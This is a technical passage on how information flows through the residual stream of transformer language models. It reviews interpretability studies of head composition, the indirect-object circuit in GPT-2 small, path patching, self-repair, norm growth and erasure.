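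This average makes the chance level easy to derive. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same mean, which must be 1/d. If we choose the axes so that a fixed direction is one of them, the squared cosine between that direction and a random one is one of these squared coordinates, so its mean is also 1/d. Averaging many such squared cosines doesn't change the mean, so the mean of C² is 1/d for any two matrices at a random angle to each other, whatever their rank. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, C is typically about √(1/768), or 0.036.

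A value of C far below 1 can still mean a close fit. If one head writes equally strongly along 64 perpendicular directions and a later head reads equally strongly along the same 64, C² is 1/64 and C is 0.125. Wang therefore measures how many standard deviations each pair's C² lies from its chance level, using an exact formula for the variance.

### A map of all the connections

Wang computed C for every pair of components (heads, neurons, embeddings and the unembedding) in which the writer comes before the reader. The study covers seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs and Pythia-6.9B about 130 billion. The calculation uses only the weights, so it doesn't require running the models on text.

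With random initial weights, only 2–3% of head pairs score more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many score more than two below. In the trained models, 70–89% of pairs fall outside this range, averaged over the three kinds of composition. Many of these pairs score below chance, so the later head reads from directions closer to perpendicular to the earlier head's output than random directions would be. Wang calls such pairs avoidant.

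In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs are above chance for K-composition and 34% are below. For Q-composition, 61% are above and 27% below. The balance reverses for V-composition, with 25% above and 65% below, and avoidant pairs outnumber coupled ones in all seven models. Wang leaves the reason open. Avoidance might keep the outputs of other heads from mixing into what a head copies, but the weights alone can't confirm this.

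Coupling appears earlier in training than avoidance. Wang followed saved versions of two Pythia models and found that within the first thousand steps, 61–84% of the pairs for Q- and K-composition were above chance and none were below. Avoidant pairs first appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and their share grew until the end of training.

Nearly half of all head pairs in GPT-2 small are significantly above chance, so that test isn't enough to pick out the important connections. Wang instead compares each pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, and keeps the outliers. This leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads. The median distance between connected heads is five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs. Wang concludes from this that communication is long-range.

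A pair of heads ten layers apart is compared only with other pairs ten layers apart, so the result shows that exceptional couplings are more common at long distances, but not that coupling is stronger there on average. When coupling is measured against the chance level instead, much of the strong coupling is between heads in layers 2 to 6 and heads one to three layers later.

### Does the map predict what the model does?

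A standard clustering algorithm divided the connected heads of GPT-2 small into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Wang also found that the strongest K-composition into each induction head came from the same previous-token head, as the theory of the induction circuit predicts.

To test whether this community does the copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model can predict the tokens only in the repeat, by copying them, so the drop in its average loss from the first block to the second measures copying. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in the community with their averages removed 94.7% of this drop. Doing the same to random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%.

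Those controls show that the number of heads doesn't explain the effect, but any set that includes the induction heads should do better than a random one. The five induction heads alone are a more informative comparison, and they accounted for 60.8%. The map therefore identified other heads that contribute to copying, even though removing most of them individually has little effect. Wang didn't test what the other four communities do.

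Wang also looked for individual directions that matter to the whole model. Wang found the ten directions that the heads' read and write matrices share most strongly, then picked the two that overlap most with position information relative to token information. Wang then removed these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

| Model | Copying removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
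|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Removing two random directions never cost more than 3% of the copying or 0.2 nats. (The table omits GPT-Neo because even random deletions removed most of its copying.)

In the last column, a rise of 1.6 nats means that the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about five on average, and a rise of 8.6 nats means that it falls by a factor of more than 5,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of 10.8 nats. The deletion therefore ruins the Pythia models' predictions in general, and losing the ability to copy could be part of that.

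The evidence that Wang's two directions have a special role in copying is better for GPT-2 small than for the two larger GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, removing Wang's pair took away 92.3% of the copying and worsened the model's predictions by 1.6 nats, while removing the two directions along which the stream varies most took away 87.4% and worsened predictions by 7.0 nats. In the two larger models, removing the directions of greatest variation took away slightly more copying than removing Wang's pair, but again worsened predictions more.

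### Possible connections and actual traffic

Virtual weights show which connections are possible, but not whether the model uses them on a given prompt. Wang likewise writes that the map "charts potential connectivity, not traffic". Two heads may have perfectly matched weights, but the first may write almost nothing on that prompt, or the second may attend to a different token.

If the directions of neurons in GPT-2 small were random, about 14 of the 623 million neuron pairs would have an absolute cosine above 0.2. Wang counted 140,927. The 2,066 pairs above 0.5 also tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The correlation makes it more likely that the model uses these connections, but doesn't prove it, because two neurons can be active together just because they respond to the same feature.

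A low coefficient doesn't rule out communication either. C averages over everything two heads read and write, so a single important direction among 64 may barely raise it. Jack Merullo and colleagues showed in 2024 that certain pairs of distant heads communicate through only a few dimensions. For the princess prompt, a map like Wang's could suggest which heads receive gender from which others, but finding out which ones do requires running the model and intervening on it.

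### Capacity and superposition

GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, so it has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but the model has 36,864 neurons, each with its own write direction. The imbalance is greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one, and just as many neurons in later layers read from it. They compare the dimensions to memory or bandwidth and expect them to be in very high demand.

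Superposition would ease this shortage by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Wang calculates that among 623 million pairs of random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine would typically be about 0.22. About 35,000 directions form that many pairs, so a stream of this width could store about 35,000 features with hardly any two overlapping by more than 0.22.

The tighter limit is on how many features can be present at once. Suppose a component reads the direction of one feature while k other features, each of strength 1, are present along random directions. Each of the others adds an error of about 0.036, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The errors partly cancel, so their typical total is √(k/768). With 25 other features present, this is 0.18, and with 100 it is 0.36. With 768 it reaches 1, as large as the feature being read.

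Superposition therefore works best if each feature is rare. Features are plausibly rare in language, since few sentences mention a princess, and those that do leave out nearly everything else a model could represent. Neurons can also remove errors too small to reach their threshold, but an attention head copies these errors along with the information because its values have no threshold.

Two features that never occur in the same text can have a large virtual weight between them just because their directions aren't quite perpendicular. Researchers call these interference weights and suspect that they do nothing useful or even make predictions slightly worse. Someone who looks only at the weights could easily mistake one for part of a circuit, and nobody knows a reliable way to remove them all.

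### Channel, memory and workspace

If the stream is a communication channel, we should expect particular components to send information to particular others. Wang's results fit this, since training makes most pairs of heads overlap either more or less than chance. But every later component whose read directions overlap with a write receives some of its information, whether or not that improves the prediction. Wang's analogy of a radio band, in which each component transmits and receives on its own frequencies, therefore fits better than a cable between two components.

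The stream works like a memory in that what a layer writes remains available, and reading it doesn't use it up. Both properties follow from the architecture. Wang's map also suggests that later layers make use of them. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' coupling to the token embedding increases with depth. The share of neurons coupled to it exceeds the share that avoid it by 8 percentage points in the first layer and by 88 in the last.

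The stream differs from a computer's memory in two ways, though. A write to the stream adds to what is there instead of replacing it, so a component has to write something's negative to erase it. Also, only later layers can read what a layer writes, even at other positions. When a head in layer 3 attends to an earlier token, it reads that token's stream as it was at the start of layer 3, without anything added by layers 4 and above.

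The idea of a workspace comes from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes running in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that many of them can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that a small part of what the residual stream contains acts as a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. The stream as a whole doesn't match the theory's description, because it is large and each head reads only a small part of it.

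They identified this part with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes to the stream affect the final layer's stream at the same position and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. Combining this average with the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the direction for "spider", for example, makes the model more likely on average to output "spider" now or later. The J-space consists of the vectors formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

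The J-space is small, as expected of a workspace. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of its directions were active at a time, and together they explained at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream. They carried meaningful content only from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end.

A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. When they swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave the answers for China. Across 192 trials with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the evidence that information is generally available is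 mixed.

Analysis of the weights showed that the middle-layer MLPs amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random directions, but hardly amplified the write directions of individual neurons at all. The definition of J-space may explain part of this difference, because the lens selects directions to which later layers are sensitive.

Finally, if the theory carries over, routine processing should work without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the stream must also hold information about the language outside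 the J-space, in a form the model uses for writing. Anthropic likewise states in its summary of the research that most of what a model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture. A transformer has no clearly separate input processors, and the sharing they found happens in one pass through the layers, whereas the theory describes feedback loops in the brain. "Workspace" is therefore a reasonable name for only a small part of the stream's contents in some tasks. The stream as a whole is closer to a memory that components read selectively.

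Choosing "her" after "The princess lost" seems more like continuing a Spanish passage than like naming its language. If so, information about gender could get from "princess" to the prediction without passing through the J-space. This is only a guess by analogy, but swapping the directions for "female" and "male" in the princess prompt and checking whether the pronoun changes would test it.

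## A traced example: how GPT-2 picks the right name

One of the most closely studied circuits in any language model handles prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", since John is the one giving. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called this task indirect object identification and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. As in the princess prompt, attention heads have to bring information from an earlier word to the last position, but here the model also has to choose between two names.

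"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 small on prompts made from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other name. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of the prompts.

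A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and answering with the one left. The circuit does something similar.

### The circuit from the first layer to the last

Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is a head in GPT-2 small's tenth layer.

The model first has to detect that "John" occurs twice. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write information about its position. Previous-token heads and induction heads produce the same information by another route. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous-token heads write that the preceding word was "John". This lets induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went", as they would on repeated text, but here later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

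This information is now in the stream at the second "John", but the model predicts the next word at "to". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") run at "to" in layers 7 and 8. They attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy information from it into the stream at "to".

The name movers, in layers 9 and 10, also run at "to". The inhibition signal enters their queries and lowers their attention to "John", so on average 0.59 of their attention goes to "Mary". They then copy "Mary", which directly raises its logit. When Kevin Wang and colleagues replaced the inhibition signal with one from an unrelated prompt, attention shifted from "Mary" back towards the first "John".

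| Heads | Run at | Attend to | Write | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | "John" came just before | Keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the first "John" is | Values and keys of S-inhibition heads |
| Induction: 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Where the first "John" is | Values and keys of S-inhibition heads |
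| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Which name to avoid | Queries of name movers |
| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" | Unembedding |
| Negative name movers: 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | The opposite of "Mary" | Unembedding |

Eight backup name movers, which matter only when the regular ones are missing, bring the total to 26 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* gives this total, and the heads it names add up to it, but the abstract on the conference's website gives 28.

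The information that the name is "Mary" stays in the stream at the "Mary" token until the name movers copy it. To check that these heads copy names in general, Kevin Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name just after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by a name mover's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. So the name is already in a form that the name movers can copy after the first layer, although eight or nine more layers run before they do.

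### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component. It measures the head's total effect but doesn't show which connection carried it. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time, from a sending head to a particular input of a receiving component. For example, this is how to test whether head 8.6 affects the query of name mover 9.9:

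1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and record the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with 8.6's output taken from the other version and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record the query that 9.9 would compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more without freezing anything, but give 9.9 the recorded query. Measure the change in the logit difference.

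Freezing the other heads in step 2 stops the change from reaching 9.9 through them. The MLP layers are not frozen, so a "direct" connection in this sense can still pass through MLPs.

If the MLP layers and the normalisation were frozen too, the query would change by exactly RW(z′ − z), where RW is the virtual weights between the two heads, and z and z′ are the sender's internal activations on the original and altered prompts. Path patching therefore accounts for what the sender wrote on these prompts, which a map of the weights leaves out. Step 3 then shows whether the change affects the answer.

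Kevin Wang and colleagues used the method to work backwards from the logits. They first patched the connection from each head to the final stream. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. They then found the duplicate-token and induction heads by patching the connections into the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous-token heads by patching the connections into the induction heads' keys.

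### A pointer as well as a name

The S-inhibition heads could mark the name to avoid by its identity ("John") or by its position in the prompt. To test these possibilities, Kevin Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Some of these prompts had different names in the same places, and others swapped the two names. The table gives the resulting logit differences. "Reversed" means the patched output pointed to "Mary" instead of "John".

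| Name information | Position information intact | Position information reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula 2.31p + 0.99t comes close to all six values, where p is 1 when the position information is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and t is 1 when the name information is intact, 0 when it is unrelated and −1 when it is reversed. Reversing the position information therefore changes the formula's result more than twice as much as reversing the name information.

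The stream at "to" therefore contains a pointer to a word elsewhere in the prompt, as well as information about the word itself. The pointer seems to depend on the distance between the two "John"s rather than their absolute positions, because patching from prompts with a longer beginning but the same distance left the logit difference unchanged. Beyond this, Kevin Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the position signal is.

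They also traced where it comes from. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with altered position information lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using different names in the same positions instead had less than 8% of that effect.

### How much the circuit accounts for

To test the whole circuit, Kevin Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on prompts containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original difference.

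This figure leaves out the MLP layers, which kept running normally. The model could still do the task with any single MLP layer removed except the first, but not with all the later ones removed. The 26 heads therefore work as a circuit only with MLP layers whose role nobody had worked out.

A high recovery figure is also weak evidence that the list of heads is complete. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Kevin Wang and colleagues therefore used a harder test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class, such as all the name movers. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, they found differences of up to 3.09,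 nearly as large as the original logit difference. So the full model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

### One dimension out of 64

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the directions in the stream that carry the inhibition signal. They first computed composition scores between whole heads, but heads known to work together often scored no higher than random pairs. They then used singular value decomposition to split a head's OV matrix into 64 rank-one components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. In each S-inhibition head, one or two components matched name mover 9.9 much better than the rest. The best component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average component.

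To test whether these components matter, they measured how much more attention head 9.9 gave to "Mary" than to the first "John". In the unmodified model, the gap was about 0.7. Deleting the best-matched component from a single S-inhibition head usually reduced it by 7–14%. Keeping only that component in each of the four heads, and deleting the other 63, left a gap of 0.3. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value left a gap of 0.04. A large part of the signal therefore travels along one direction per head, which isn't the direction in which the head writes most strongly.

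The researchers also produced the signal artificially by replacing the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's write direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 attended less to the first name or the second. The vector came from the model's weights, not the prompt, so it couldn't contain either name.

They also tested the effect on the model's final answer, not just on attention, by patching these directions between prompts that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, but it switched the model's answer to the other name in only 35% of cases. The signal strongly affects the answer but doesn't determine it alone. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) likewise finds that several heads contribute. On its measure of whether a set of heads is sufficient, no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but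 three of the four S-inhibition heads together passed the threshold of 0.9.

Merullo and colleagues then moved from two names to longer lists of objects. The first sentence lists some objects to buy, the second repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse quickly as the list grows. With more than two objects, scaling one component could direct head 9.9 only to the first or the last object, so they used three components, one from head 7.9 and two from head 8.6, and set each to values between −100 and 100. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made head 9.9 attend to different items on the list, whatever the objects were. The regions shrank with every added item and began to break up at around nine or ten items.

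Finally, the researchers set the three components to the region for the correct item. Accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four. This shows that the channel can select an item, and that GPT-2 small often fails to set it correctly. It doesn't give the model a way to find the answer, because the researchers had to know where the correct item was to choose the region.

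Merullo and colleagues believe that longer lists are harder partly because they crowd this small space. The shrinking regions fit that explanation, though longer lists may also be harder for other reasons. They found no component that stood out in the connection between previous-token and induction heads, so not every connection was this narrow. They looked for the inhibition channel in only one other model, Pythia-160m, where one S-inhibition head also relied mainly on a single component.

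### When other heads take over

When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now supplying the right name. They called the eight most important of these backup name movers. Four of the eight behaved much like regular name movers even before the removal, while others copied both names equally or preferred "John".

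Ablation alone would therefore make the name movers look unimportant, even though they contribute more to the answer than any other heads in the intact model. It would also fail to reveal the backups, because removing one has little effect while the name movers are working.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in 2023 when they removed whole attention layers from a model answering factual prompts, and named it the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that the rest of the model makes up for when that head is removed.

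Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much from token to token that averages describe it poorly. On some tokens the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair doesn't involve other heads. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream vector shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and increases all the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and do so less once the head is removed.

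In the name task, other heads do account for much of the self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is stronger evidence of compensation than the rise alone, because it shows that the answer depends on the backups' response. Normalisation explains little of that response, since the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance with normalisation held fixed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to the negative name movers.

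Gong and colleagues use the problem to find hidden backups. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The high score is partly expected, because Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. But the method also worked in eight other models, where the heads it picked completed a circuit for repeated text better than random heads did.

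It is still unclear why models repair themselves. Kevin Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause may be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, so the model learns to work without them. Rushing and Nanda consider another explanation, in which many heads can do the same job, but later heads don't do it if an earlier one already has. In support, they gave the backups the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. They also saw backups copying names in ordinary text with no ablation. If this explanation is right, the backups copy names whenever earlier heads haven't, whether or not any heads have been removed. But Rushing and Nanda also mention that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, which is evidence against the explanation as a general account.

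They think self-repair is tolerable in most circuit studies. These studies mainly need to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a partly repaired head usually still shows a clear effect. This argument is weaker for narrow tasks such as this one, where compensation can be almost complete.

### Prompts that repeat both names

If the circuit works by ruling out the repeated name, it should fail when both names are repeated. Kevin Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. Repeating the right name causes more errors, as expected, but the model still gets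 most of these prompts right.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on prompts like these and on prompts that mention the right name three times.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
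| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the altered prompts, the original circuit does better than the full model it is supposed to explain, because of how researchers isolate the circuit. The original prompts repeat only the wrong name, so researchers run the circuit's duplicate-token heads only at the second "John" and replace their outputs everywhere else with averages. On the altered prompts, this removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated too, which the full model still receives, so the circuit avoids "John" every time.

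Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits with path patching. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections from the second mention of "Mary" and another 10 from the third. These circuits recover a little under 80% of the full model's logit difference. The heads thus generalise better than the three-step description of what they do. More accurately, S-inhibition heads receive competing signals about both repeated names. With both names repeated, the model's logit difference was about 2.8 when the right name came first in the prompt and 1.2 when it came second.

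All of these tests used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Models with the same architecture differ in how they distribute the task across heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* examines five such models, trained the same way but from different random starting weights. At a threshold of 0.95, two heads were sufficient in some and three in others, while GPT-2 small needed four.

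The very narrow channels in GPT-2 small may be partly a feature of small models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for subspaces of the stream that carry the choice of name in six models. In GPT-2 small, 13 dimensions of the stream at the second mention of the repeated name were enough to meet the paper's cutoff, without using any other position. At the same position, GPT-2 medium needed 64 dimensions, Qwen2.5 needed 200 and Gemma-2 needed 448. In GPT-2 large and LLaMA-3.1, neither that position nor the last position was enough by itself.

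## What keeps information in the stream and what removes it

Once a component writes a vector to the stream, it stays in the sum at its position unless a later component cancels it. But later components read the whole normalised total, not the vector by itself, so the information can become hard to use in several ways. The rest of the stream can grow until the vector is a tiny share of the total, or a later component can write the vector's negative. Other writes can overlap with the direction a component reads, and the model can also move the information to a different direction.

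### Dilution

Because of normalisation, a write that stays the same size while the stream doubles in length reaches later components at half its former strength.

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the residual stream vector at every layer of several open models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or about 4.9-fold in total. Because components normalise the stream before reading it, a write of fixed size made at layer 5 would reach a component at layer 41 at about a fifth of its original strength. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth with depth as well known in transformers that normalise before each read.

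Whether a sixth is enough depends on what else the component reads. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions, and LayerNorm scales the copy to a length of √1600 = 40 before applying its gains. Suppose a head's write has 20% of the stream's length when the head adds it. A component that reads exactly along the write's direction gets 0.2 × 40 = 8 from it. If the rest of the stream points in a random direction, it typically adds or subtracts about 1, because a length of 40 spread evenly over 1,600 dimensions is 1 in each. Forty layers later, the write contributes only 8 / 5.8 ≈ 1.4, while the rest still contributes about 1. Larger read weights wouldn't help, because they would increase both numbers by the same factor.

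*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the stream tends to get longer when updates are perpendicular to it or positively correlated with it. But perpendicular updates of constant size would make its length grow only with the square root of the number of layers. A perpendicular update would have to be 30% as long as the stream to produce 4.5% growth per layer. Heimersheim and Turner found that the outputs in GPT-2 XL were too short for this, so they must partly point along the existing stream and reinforce it. Information that later layers reinforce this way is diluted more slowly than the calculation above suggests.

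The growth also seems to come partly from the weights. The norms of the heads' OV matrices increased about as fast as the attention outputs did. When Heimersheim and Turner fed the MLP layers random inputs of a fixed size, the outputs grew at the expected rate from layer 30 to layer 43, though the norms of the MLP weight matrices did not grow at that rate.

Their favoured explanation, which they offer only as a guess, is that a model can more easily drown out old information than delete it. To delete a vector v, a component has to write −v, but it receives v divided by the length of the stream, which varies. If its weights are right for a stream of length 100, then at length 80 it writes −1.25v and leaves −0.25v behind, and at length 125 it writes −0.8v and leaves 0.2v. Making each new write 4.5% larger than the last avoids this problem. They were surprised to find that the stream gets shorter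 in the later layers of some models from the research group EleutherAI, which can happen only if components cancel part of what is there.

As the stream grows, late layers can also have less effect on it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the size of each layer's output relative to the length of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Where the ratio is small, a layer can hardly change the stream's direction, so information from earlier layers is more likely to survive. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so discourages late layers from compensating with larger vectors.

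### Heads that erase another head's output

Deletion does happen, though. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream of 512 dimensions. They measured how much of a component's output b remains in the stream x with the projection ratio

(x · b) / ‖b‖²

If b is (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 3), the ratio is 1. If a later head writes (−1.8, 0), the stream becomes (0.2, 3) and the ratio falls to 0.1.

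For head 0.2, in the first layer, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads ran. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2's output, and together they typically removed 90.7% of it. In a quarter of cases they removed less than 70%, and in another quarter they overshot, removing more than 112.8%. Such errors would be expected from heads that don't receive the stream's length, although varying attention weights could also cause them.

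To check that the six heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the input to the six heads' value matrices, without changing the residual stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91. The six heads therefore erase head 0.2's output mostly through V-composition, with their OV matrices turning it into something close to its negative.

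Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components clear old information from the stream to free up room. The experiment shows that the other heads remove head 0.2's output, but not that they do so to free up room. It also doesn't identify any component that uses the output before they remove it.

Erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading, because the method credits head 0.2 with an effect on the logits that other heads cancel. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution assigns a sizeable share of this prediction to head 0.2. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution stayed the same, so it could not have reflected information from the prompt. Four other heads with high attributions lost much of theirs in the same test. Across ordinary text, the erasing heads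 cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution on average. These results cover one head in one small model, so they don't establish how common such erasure is.

*Copy Suppression* describes a more selective kind of removal by GPT-2 small's head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in the name task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

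The head's weights fit this description. In a simplified test, for 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the head's attention score was highest for the token that the stream was predicting. In 84.7% of cases, attending to a token made its logit one of the ten that fell most. When the researchers deleted everything the head did except suppressing the attended tokens that the model already predicted most strongly, the model's predictions changed 76.9% less than when they deleted the head's whole direct effect.

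Head 10.7 removes the prediction of "love" at "and" but doesn't change the stream at "love", which still contains the word. The stream at "and" may also hold other information about "love". In the princess prompt, a head like this probably wouldn't lower the prediction of "her", because "her" hasn't appeared yet.

Larger models may erase a lot too. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. The cosine is negative when a layer partly cancels the stream and positive when it reinforces it. It was mostly positive in the early layers, then largely negative until the middle of the model, where it switched to positive. This measure can't show which information a layer cancels, and it can miss a layer that cancels something old while writing something new in a perpendicular direction.

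### Interference in a shared subspace

Interference, unlike dilution, can reverse a reading. If positive values along some direction mean "female", enough overlapping writes with negative values can change the reading for "princess" from female to male in any component that reads this direction. The earlier estimate of this error assumed that unrelated features spread over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's stream. If a model mostly uses fewer dimensions, its features overlap more.

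Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, estimated how many dimensions are in use. He didn't measure the released GPT-2 small but a model of the same architecture that he trained himself. The method is to collect many stream vectors, find the perpendicular directions along which they vary and compute the variance λ along each. The participation ratio is then

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the variance is equal along n directions and zero along the rest, the ratio is n. If four directions have variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0, the ratio is 100 / 82 ≈ 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them. Oskin first excluded a few coordinates with extremely high variance, which would otherwise have dominated the result.

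In the middle layers of the model, the ratio was roughly 170 to 195. Pooling the vectors from layers 8 to 11 gave a ratio of 183, slightly above the highest ratio for any one of those layers, about 175. Oskin estimates that the pooled ratio would have been around 600 if the four layers had used separate subspaces. He concludes that the layers share one working subspace, which leaves about 580 of the 768 dimensions free.

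The other 580 dimensions are "free" only in a loose sense, because the stream may still vary a little along them. The participation ratio is an effective count that squares the variances, so small ones barely affect it. Wang, Ge and colleagues measured effective rank, which gives weak directions more weight, and found it was about 90% of the stream's width. Their result and Oskin's can both be right, since a stream can vary along nearly all its dimensions but much more strongly along some of them.

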